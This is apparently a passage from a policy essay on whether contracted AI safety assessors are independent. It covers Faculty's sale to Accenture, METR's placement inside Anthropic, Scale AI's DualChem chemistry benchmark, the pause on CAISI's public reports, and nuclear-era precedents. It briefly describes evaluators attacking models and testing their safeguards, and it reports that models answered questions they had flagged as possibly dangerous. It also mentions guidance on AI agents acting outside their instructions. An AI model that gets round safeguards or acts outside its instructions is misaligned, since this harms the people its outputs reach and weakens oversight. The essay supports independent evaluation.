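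The gain depends more on who chooses the assessor than on who provides the money. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for their central pool themselves, but a levy on the factories could have funded it just as well, as long as no factory could pick its auditor or withhold the fee. Governments could fund AI assessment in the same way. Rubio-Licht reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body could assign assessors and pay them from a common fund. Each company would then no longer choose its own assessor, though the companies might still choose the people who assign them.

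State payment leaves several problems unsolved. An assessor on a fixed fee can still save money by doing less work, as the government accused USIS of doing. The assessor may also have, or want, AI companies as clients. A government that pays the assessor can also pressure it. AISI's contracts only partly resemble the reformed system in Gujarat, since the award notices mention neither back-checks nor pay for accuracy, the two parts of that system for which Duflo and colleagues had some separate evidence.

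Who pays the assessor also has a limited effect on access. A pollution auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from the factory's outlet pipe, but an AI assessor depends on the developer for access. If that access is voluntary, the developer can give a demanding assessor three days with an unreleased model and a friendlier one three weeks, even if the state pays both.

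## Can an assessor that also works for AI companies judge them for the state?

Even when a government chooses and pays its own assessor, the assessor's bigger customers can still be AI developers. This is a conflict of interest because it gives the assessor a reason to prefer one answer. People arguing about AI evaluation often wrongly treat such a conflict as evidence that the assessor gave that answer.

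### Faculty's other customers

Faculty, which won DSIT's earliest published contract for AI safety research, advises companies and public bodies on how to use AI. It has run tests for AISI since 2023. It had at least £26.6 million of government contracts, including some with the NHS and the Department for Education, according to Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*. Faculty's two AISI contracts with published prices come to about £786,000, or 3% of that sum, so nearly all of its public income came from other government customers, who would rather hear that AI is safe to use. In September 2025 one department hired it to help build central AI infrastructure. Contracts Finder (2025) lists the job at £600,000, with a ceiling of about £3 million for the first year.

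Faculty's customers included AI developers too. The Stack (2026) names OpenAI among Faculty's clients, and ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption* mentions safety work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Faculty also resold OpenAI's models and advised clients on using them. If it had found one of those models dangerous, it would have had to report bad news about both a customer and a product it sold.

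Most of the press criticism was about drones. The Morning Star reported that Faculty was working with a start-up called Hadean on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring autonomous swarms. *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025) reported that the company's defence unit had around 70 people. Its head, Andrew van der Lem, said of the coverage, "Lots of people got in touch and treated it as an advert." He also said that Faculty worked only for countries allied with Britain and let staff opt out of defence projects.

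Van der Lem responds to the objection that Faculty shouldn't build military AI, but mostly leaves open whether it should also test models for AISI. On that narrower question, Faculty's drone work looks less troubling than its OpenAI business. A firm that resells a chatbot has a reason to hide that the chatbot can help someone make a pathogen. A firm that sells drone software has no obvious reason to do so, though it may want relaxed rules for military AI. Coulter also reported that Faculty and the French developer Mistral had a partnership under which they would help each other find clients, so Faculty stood to benefit from Mistral's success as well as OpenAI's.

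### Accenture buys the assessor

On 6 January 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty for an undisclosed price (Bloomberg, *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push*, 2026). It completed the purchase in March. About 400 people joined Accenture from Faculty, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer (Chowdhry, *Accenture Completes Acquisition Of Faculty To Expand AI Capabilities*, 2026).

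Accenture doesn't build frontier models, but it makes money by getting businesses to adopt them. A month before the Faculty deal, it had set up a joint business group with Anthropic to train around 30,000 people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in its largest deployment of the tool (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*). The companies also agreed to co-invest in a Claude centre inside Accenture. In the week Accenture announced that it had completed the Faculty purchase, it told investors it expected to more than double its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir over the coming year, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026).

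Then, on 18 September, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty leads the work, including attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, several times the combined maximum value of the 23 British contracts signed between 2023 and 2025. Not all of that money will go to Faculty, but AISI is now a very small customer by comparison.

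Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic had conceded the main objection in its announcement. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but it is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet.

It is unclear whether Faculty still works for AISI. Its second priced contract, from 2024, was to improve AISI's account of how attackers get round a model's safeguards, and Faculty now tests safeguards for Anthropic. What Faculty learned working for AISI should make it better at testing for Anthropic, which AISI may welcome. But AISI keeps its methods from developers so that its tests stay valid. Unless Faculty prevents its two teams from sharing what they know, a developer could benefit from work that the British government bought to check developers.

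### Access, jobs and shared funders

Fees are the most visible of these ties, but access to the companies' models may matter more. A specialist assessor can make up a lost fee elsewhere, but it can't replace a frontier model that a company no longer lets it test.

METR, the nonprofit that worked with Britain's Taskforce in 2023 under the name ARC Evals, placed six people inside Anthropic in October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. How much this power matters depends on who decides what counts as sensitive, because almost any detailed account of a dangerous ability could be called a security risk.

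Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The second point is hard to dispute, but it also applies to much of AISI's testing, which relies on developers' cooperation.

A contractor that also works for a developer has a worry that AISI's own staff don't. If its report to the government embarrasses the developer, the developer can end its own contract with the contractor or give it less time with the next model. An assessor who hopes to be invited back may choose milder words without being threatened or asked, and would have little reason to tell anyone afterwards.

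People also move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, then worked in philanthropy, and now runs the evaluation group Guidelight. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this disclosure and gives METR some credit for its candour, but argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to step aside.

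A former employer is a poor guide to someone's views, though. Heidy Khlaaf worked on safety at OpenAI, led Trail of Bits' evaluation work for the Taskforce, and is now one of the industry's sharpest critics. The prospect of a future job probably influences testers more than a past one does. The Taskforce admitted that it couldn't match what AI companies pay, and neither can most nonprofits, so a young tester may well hope to work one day for the company they are testing.

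Shared funders are harder to assess. Bak-Coleman traced the backers of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had been set up with oil money.

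The comparison is fair when it comes to public trust, and Bak-Coleman says his concern is structure and perception, not anyone's motives. It is less clear which way the money would bias an assessment. Many of these donors give because they think AI could be catastrophic. A donor who believes that and also owns part of a developer has reasons to welcome both an alarming report and a reassuring one.

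Donors could have a steadier effect on which dangers get studied. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable, and that talk of an arms race and of speculative "existential" risks has skewed their answers. If a government hires three nonprofits with the same donors, all three may test carefully for the same kind of harm and overlook another, whether or not the paper is right to dismiss existential risk.

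### When the developer supplies the method

A government can also rely on AI developers to identify the risks of their own products. Some of the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies included "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict the dangers of their future products. The rationale in the contracts was that the leading labs have the clearest view of what is coming and could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this kind of self-reporting a conflict of interest in comments to The Intercept that the institute republished.

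Developers probably know the most about their next models, so officials should ask them for forecasts. But if nobody else makes a forecast, officials can discount a developer's estimate of a risk but can't correct for a risk it never mentioned, and every test based on the forecast will miss that risk too.

### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI sells training data and testing to the companies that build frontier models. It also advises governments, including through the Pentagon work described earlier. In February 2025 it signed a cooperative research agreement to develop new tests with the US institute now called CAISI. Four months later Meta, whose models such tests might cover, bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI and Google, both customers, reportedly pulled back from Scale within weeks.

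Under this type of agreement an agency can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, so Scale isn't a contractor in the strict sense. That saves public money. It also means the purchasing rules on contractors' conflicts of interest don't apply directly, and Scale has to recover its costs some other way, perhaps by selling similar tests to other agencies.

The partnership's first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, which experts curated and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good purpose or a bad one, whereas older benchmarks used openly harmful requests.

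Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous.

This picture of the industry is unflattering, which is slight evidence against the idea that Scale is lenient with developers in general, but it doesn't settle whether Scale would be lenient with one of them. A reader would want to know whether Meta's models were among the 30, who chose the expert ratings of severity, and who inside Scale can see the questions. Access to the questions matters because Scale keeps them private so that models can't train on them, but it also supplies training data.

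DualChem also can't do everything Scale hopes. Its research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets from a model, but a question set measures only what the model knows.

Scale has publicly argued for more work of this kind. In its May 2026 post *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation*, Scale complained that the government depends too heavily on developers to assess and disclose the risks of their own systems, and that developers control what gets tested and how. It proposed a framework in which "third-party evaluators are the backbone". These evaluators would build the benchmarks and run the tests, while agencies would choose the subjects and interpret the results. Scale says this would need no new legislation.

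The post is an advertisement, but its complaint is right, and Scale does leave a real role for officials. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, says the government chose chemistry. The weakness is in the steps between choosing a subject and reading a result, where an assessor has most of its discretion. Those steps are the questions, the baseline, the elicitation and the grading. An agency that controls only the choice of subject and the reading of the result would need other ways to find out what happened in between.

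Even if Scale behaves perfectly, Meta's stake could also make the government's assessments worse by leading rival developers to refuse access. A rival has good reason not to hand an unreleased model to a firm that Meta partly owns. The Air Force had much the same trouble with Ramo-Wooldridge, whose advice other manufacturers distrusted because of its backer.

### Rules that assessors propose for themselves

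The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared with more than 100 signatures on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. Under its conditions, frontier developers may not own or govern an evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, and have funding they are confident they won't lose over an unflattering report.

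Accenture fails the second of these on any ordinary reading, since its staff are Anthropic's largest group of Claude Code users and the two companies sell services together. Scale's position is less certain, because owning 49% of a company isn't the same as controlling it. The letter still allows a developer to pay an evaluator an ordinary fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The hope of being hired again could therefore sway an evaluator, as it could in Gujarat, unless its funding is protected after an unflattering report. The letter calls for that protection but doesn't say how to provide it.

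Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should have relevant expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. Its criteria also cover financial and operational dependence. Accenture could plausibly pass a test of dependence, because it had $18 billion in revenue in a single quarter and could survive without Anthropic. A small nonprofit with no other business could fail that test and still meet the Forum's standard. The two standards identify different problems, and a government would do well to ask about both.

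Under METR's policy, staff write down every potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading the disclosure. Bak-Coleman quotes this test approvingly but doubts that METR and its peers would pass it. The test is a good one, but METR applies it to itself. As of 2025, METR said it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it had accepted free access to models and computing credits, so it still depends on the companies for access.

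Other organisations that assess AI for governments have stronger links to the letter than to any detailed policy of this kind. The heads of FAR.AI and SaferAI, an engineering manager at SecureBio and a member of METR's policy staff all signed it in a personal capacity, so their employers aren't bound. However, the Forum counts METR and SecureBio among the early adopters of its AEF-1 standard, which sets out terms for outside evaluations.

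SecureBio will probably be the first test case for such rules. It already works for both the US government and the EU, and Anthropic now names it as one of its own evaluators. It could assess the same Claude model for all three. If it first reassures Anthropic about a model, it will find it awkward to warn the EU about that model later, even if no money is at stake, because it would have to contradict its own earlier work.

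### The case for using them anyway

The best defence of these assessors is that they learned the job from developers. METR had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the British government employed anyone who could do the same. An assessor that has never handled an unreleased model is independent but may miss problems. Less experienced auditors reported fewer violations in the factories that Short and colleagues studied.

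The need for expertise justifies some ties to AI companies much better than others. Testing a developer's models teaches an assessor how to test models, while reselling those models or training 30,000 consultants to use them mostly brings in revenue. A government could accept the first kind of tie and refuse the second without losing much expertise.

The small number of qualified firms is a weaker excuse than it was in 2023, at least for cyber work. AISI had eighteen bidders for its largest cyber contract, so it could presumably have ruled out any with large developer clients and still had a choice. It would have less choice in chemistry and biology, where specialists are scarcer.

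Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, and there is no good argument against it, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If a firm that earns a tenth of its income from the developer reports "no material uplift," the official reading the report has to decide whether to give that finding a little less weight or none at all. An official who can examine the firm's method may be able to judge, but one who can't will probably either ignore the disclosure or throw away a good report.

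Using several assessors is more promising. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to embed more than one organisation and to let them publish their disagreements, and Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. How much this helps depends on whether the assessors make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three assessors has a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if half of each assessor's misses have a common cause, such as the developer giving all three a restricted version of the model, then all three miss it about 10% of the time, which is more than twelve times as often. Shared donors, question sets and dependence on one developer's goodwill could all be common causes, so three assessors with different clients are much more useful than three with the same ties.

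### Has anyone shown a biased finding?

None of the critics described above identifies a finding that changed because of a developer's influence. The case against Faculty is based on its customers, the case against Scale on its owner, and Bak-Coleman's case against the evaluators on their donors and careers. These are reasons for suspicion, but they do not prove that a developer influenced any finding.

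The lack of a proven case is only mildly comforting, because outsiders rarely have the information needed to prove one. The studies of Gujarat's auditors and of bond ratings each had a second reading or rating to compare with the first. For AI, someone would need to compare how an assessor treats its clients' models and other companies' models, and have a second team repeat some of the tests on each. No outsider could do this with the public record, because contractors' results for governments are often confidential.

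AISI could come closer to checking whether contractors with developer clients consistently find less than its own testers do. It has hired several contractors, its own staff test many of the same developers' models, and it can ask each supplier for a list of clients. It may already have the test results needed for the comparison.

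## What happens when the government dislikes the finding?

A government, like a developer, may want a particular answer, perhaps because it has promoted an industry, told voters that the industry is safe, or planned its defence budget around a threat. If a finding is inconvenient, officials can choose a different assessor, summarise the report in their own way, keep it secret, end the contract, or allow its publication but disown it. The best-documented American cases concern nuclear weapons and nuclear power, where the risks were also hard to measure and much of the evidence was secret.

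### Team B

In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the US president thought the CIA was understating the Soviet nuclear threat. They had some reason to think so, because in the 1960s the agency had repeatedly forecast fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused in 1975 to let outsiders redo the annual estimate, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

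Three outside panels, together called Team B, received the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts. Two studied missile accuracy and air defences. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders wanted. According to its report, the organisers had deliberately picked members who took "a more somber view" of the threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel concluded that the CIA had counted weapons and neglected intentions, and that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

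Later evidence mostly went against the panel. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without sonar, and suggested that this might mean the navy had already deployed one in secret. Reviewers of AI trials who treat a null result as proof of safety also read too much into a lack of evidence.

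An internal review in 1989 found that the CIA's own estimates from 1974 onwards had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, so Team B had pushed for a correction in the wrong direction. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates, later judged that nearly all of the panel's criticisms were mistaken. The panel was right that Soviet generals made serious plans for fighting a nuclear war. But former Soviet officials told interviewers for a Pentagon study, finished in 1995, that the high command expected such a war to be a catastrophe.

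A team set up to argue the other side doesn't have to be balanced, and the CIA's analysts probably did need a challenge. The problem was that nobody appointed a panel of people who thought the CIA was too pessimistic. The Senate intelligence committee made much the same criticism in 1978. The official estimate of December 1976 was more pessimistic than the one before it, though those involved disagreed about how much Team B had influenced it.

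Nobody had to tell Pipes's panel what to conclude. A minister who thinks AI testers are too alarmist or too complacent could likewise get a report more to their liking just by choosing who writes it. The award notice would show an ordinary contract with a qualified expert.

### Nuclear accidents

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, which a group of universities ran under contract, to update a 1957 study of the worst accident a reactor could have. The 1957 study estimated up to 3,400 deaths. The new calculations, which assumed larger reactors, raised that to about 45,000.

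The commission never published a report on this work. It told Congress in 1965 that the damage could be substantially greater than in the older study, but released the working papers only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue. Its argument for holding back was that a worst case means little without an estimate of its probability, which nobody could yet calculate.

It then paid for an attempt to do so. From 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. Saul Levine, a commission official, ran the staff. They traced how a series of failures could melt a reactor's core, estimated the probability of each failure and combined the results. They put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, that would mean about one meltdown every 200 years.

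By the time the final report came out in October 1975, Congress had split the commission, and its regulatory half had become the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most people who read any of the study read its executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It put a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. It also rated a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people, with 100 reactors running, as about as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many. These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident, although the study estimated that the worst accident would kill far more people through cancer years later.

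Under pressure from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 the group praised the basic method and recommended using it more widely. The group couldn't say whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. It also found the calculations hard to follow and called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

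That was more than three years after publication. In the meantime, Congress had renewed the law that limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and voters in seven states had rejected restrictions on nuclear power. No one can know how much the summary affected either.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important causes of accidents, and both played a part. The summary discussed meteors instead of these causes. When a government buys an AI assessment, who writes the summary may matter as much as who runs the tests. The NRC deserves credit for commissioning a review that embarrassed it and then acting on the result.

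### A contract that ended

In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission began paying Thomas Mancuso, of the University of Pittsburgh, to study whether radiation harmed workers at its plants. In 1974 a health official in Washington state found more cancer deaths than expected among workers at Hanford, where the government made plutonium. The commission asked Mancuso to say publicly that his data showed no such effect. He refused because cancer can take decades to appear and he thought it was too early to say.

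The following year, officials told Mancuso that his contract would end in 1977 because he was close to retirement. He believed they were punishing him for refusing. A House subcommittee held hearings on the dispute. In 1977 Mancuso, Alice Stewart and George Kneale reported that low doses of radiation had raised cancer deaths at Hanford. Other statisticians, including some who took over the work, thought the effect was much smaller or limited to rare cancers.

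The officials decided to end the contract before Mancuso had an alarming result, so they can't have been reacting to one. If he was right about their motive, they ended it because he declined to give a reassurance. An AI assessor could be asked for a similar reassurance in the week of a model's launch, when the truthful answer is that the tests aren't finished.

When the Pentagon cut off the Institute for Defense Analyses in 2025, it gave efficiency as the reason. A government that ends a contract because of a finding rarely has to admit it, since it can nearly always give another plausible explanation.

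### The Gladstone report

A government can also allow a report to be published but distance itself from it. In late 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and staff at the leading developers. Its report, *Defense in Depth*, came out in March 2024.

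It warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction. It recommended a new federal agency and a legal limit on the computing power used to train any model. Developers would need the agency's permission to train models above a lower limit. It also urged the government to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that let anyone run and modify them.

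The report opened with a disclaimer that it didn't reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. A department spokesperson repeated this to CNN, and the White House pointed to President Biden's existing executive order. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at a Washington think tank, told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training, and it never did.

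Readers had reason to be cautious about the evidence. Gladstone reported that some staff at the leading developers privately put the chance of an AI incident with global, irreversible effects during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. No such incident happened, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates, because even the highest made an incident unlikely. The bigger weakness is that the sources were anonymous, so nobody outside Gladstone could judge how representative they were.

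This was a fairly healthy way to handle unwelcome advice. The contractor said what it thought, the public could read it, and the government was free to disagree. But because the disclaimer made clear that the department hadn't endorsed the report, no official had to explain whether the extinction warning was wrong or the remedy too costly.

### The pause on CAISI's reports

One ongoing case involves the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The pause was to last while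 agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June, and CAISI was to keep testing models internally.

Officials' stated concern was that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". According to his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), under the executive order the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency are to run a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. What the process measures matters as much as its secrecy, because even an honestly run test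 of cyber ability could miss a model that is dangerous mainly in biology.

The pause didn't end all publication. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. An assessment of Z.ai's next model followed on 17 September, according to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The centre also published general guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October, deals with AI agents that act outside their instructions. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, covers how to run uplift studies.

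The centre still publishes research, but no report on any leading American model by name. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it reported on 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The centre's Kimi K3 assessment shows that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but does not name them or their developers. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. On a test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 cases on average. The GLM-5.2 assessment does name American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but both were several months old by then.

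It is less clear how much the June instruction changed. On NIST's list of the centre's releases, every report on a named model since the centre's 2025 reorganisation seems to concern a Chinese one. The last American model listed appears to be OpenAI's o1, which the centre tested jointly with Britain in December 2024. The pause may have stopped reports that were about to appear, or it may have formalised an existing practice.

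The security argument is reasonable for some results. A detailed account of how to get round an American model's safeguards would help attackers, and a developer that voluntarily shares an unreleased model may stop if the government publicises its faults. But the argument doesn't explain the whole pattern. The Kimi K3 assessment reported publicly that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, days before Moonshot was due to let anyone download it. Attackers would arguably have soon found this out themselves. Publishing a Chinese model's weaknesses is also useful to American companies, and Budd praised CAISI for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

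Security is an even weaker explanation for another gap in what CAISI publishes. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary on 13 August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its own AI plan to study this and to publish "as appropriate". CAISI's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities, safeguards and security, but not propaganda. The omission could be deliberate, diplomatic, or the result of a small team running out of time.

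The rules for testing American models are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August without releasing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework lets anyone publish a worrying result.

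### The centre's new reporting line

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, which the story doesn't name. Critics feared this would politicise the work and that someone might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

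The centre was never independent of the president, since the commerce secretary works for him. The larger concern is informal pressure. Congress knows whom to question if the secretary orders a change to a report, but a White House aide's suggestion in a phone call may leave no record, and freedom of information law doesn't cover the president's closest advisers.

The centre is also poorly placed to resist. Its first director of 2026, Collin Burns, lasted four days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that Burns had just come from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department praised his replacement, Chris Fall, without explaining the change. Fall resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The head of NIST has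 been acting director since.

A government can also ignore its testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration restricted access to it, but that the results had little influence on the decision. It also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. Findings about American models can therefore reach the public without teaching attackers how to exploit the vulnerabilities, though the developer decides what to publish.

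### Contractors and civil servants

If the work of a firm that writes tests for NIST reaches the public only through the agency's reports, a pause on those reports hides the firm's findings too. Neither summary of the July assessments names a contractor, so the public can't credit a firm for finding something alarming in an American model or blame it for missing the problem. The agency is then the firm's only important audience, and the firm will soon learn which findings the agency likes.

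The outcome depends largely on whether the assessor may publish independently. Scale AI, the centre's research partner, published its chemistry results in October, well after the reported pause. Mancuso could publish because he had a university post and colleagues willing to analyse the data with him, advantages that a small firm bound by a confidentiality clause lacks.

Civil servants are harder to remove than contractors. An American agency normally needs a documented reason to dismiss one, although the Trump administration has been trying since 2025 to remove that protection from some policy posts. Federal whistleblower law also generally lets them give the press evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger, provided it isn't classified and no statute forbids its disclosure. Staff at the NSA and other intelligence agencies come under separate, tighter rules. But superiors can still refuse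 to publish civil servants' work, reassign them or shrink their office, as the Pentagon did with its weapons testers. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press stayed anonymous to protect staff still at the centre, which suggests that legal protection doesn't make people feel safe.

The equivalent law for contractors' employees protects those who go to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, but doesn't mention the press. It bars the firm from punishing the employee but doesn't stop the agency from dropping the firm.

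The firm itself has some constitutional protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish collector in Kansas had lost his county contract after criticising the county's commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the government generally can't end a contract in retaliation for what the contractor says on public matters. It left open whether this protects a bidder with no existing contract. In 2006, the Court held that public employees have no such protection for what they say as part of their job. If courts apply that rule to contractors, an assessor could lose its contract over the report it was hired to write, even though it would still be protected if it wrote a newspaper column about AI risk.

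Even a firm with a valid legal claim would struggle to prove it, especially against an agency like NIST that can stop placing orders.

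## Who answers when a contracted assessment is wrong?

An assessor can lose its contract if officials dislike its report. If the report is wrong, the consequences for the assessor depend on who discovers the error and what they can prove.

In a hypothetical case, a government agency pays a firm £400,000 to test whether a new model would give attackers serious help breaking into a water company's control systems. The contract asks for "adequate elicitation". The firm plans six weeks of it, stops after two and reports "no serious help". The developer releases the model. Eight months later, two people use it to disable a treatment works, and 30 people die. The attackers' chat logs show that they relied on scaffolding the firm had meant to try in its third week. Few real cases would leave such clear evidence, so this is close to the strongest case a claimant could hope for.

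### One contract, clause by clause

The agency's rights come mainly from its contract. Award notices leave out most of the terms, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published the order form for a job that Faculty did for AISI. The form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), is dated 20 December 2024 and follows a government template for buying AI services.

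| Subject | Terms in the form | Effect in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months, with an option for three more | The job ends before the attack, but the form closes with "Execution by deed", and English law usually allows twelve years to sue on a deed |
| Supervision | Weekly progress reports and weekly meetings | Officials have a chance to notice that testing has stopped |
| Pay | Monthly in arrears, from a rate card | The firm gains less by stopping early than it would on a fixed price |
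| Computing costs | Faculty pays up to a redacted limit, DSIT pays the rest | Below the limit, the firm saves money on every test run it skips |
| Poor work | A schedule on rectification plans, but no service credits (price cuts for missed targets) | Officials can demand a plan for putting the work right, but get no automatic discount |
| Liability | A limit set in the government's standard terms, with no extra insurance and no guarantee | No other company has promised to pay if the firm can't |
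| Results | AISI owns them; Faculty gets a perpetual licence, but must give notice before reusing them, and AISI can refuse with reasonable justification | AISI can rerun the tests without the firm |

The clause on results is good for the government. It would also let AISI object if Faculty wanted to reuse the work for a developer such as Anthropic, though Faculty's testers would still know which attacks worked.

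The standard terms usually cap a supplier's liability at £5 million or 150% of a year's charges, whichever is greater, so the cap for a £400,000 job would be £5 million. The agency would probably recover far less. It would first have to prove that the firm had failed to use reasonable skill and care, since even a careful tester can reach a wrong answer. The firm could reply that officials had heard about the shortened testing at a weekly meeting and didn't object. Even if the agency won, damages would cover only its own losses, and most of the losses from the attack fell on the victims and the water company, so the agency might recover little more than the fee it paid.

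A rectification plan would have been useful before the release, but a firm's offer to complete weeks three to six afterwards would help very little.

### Fraud claims and bans

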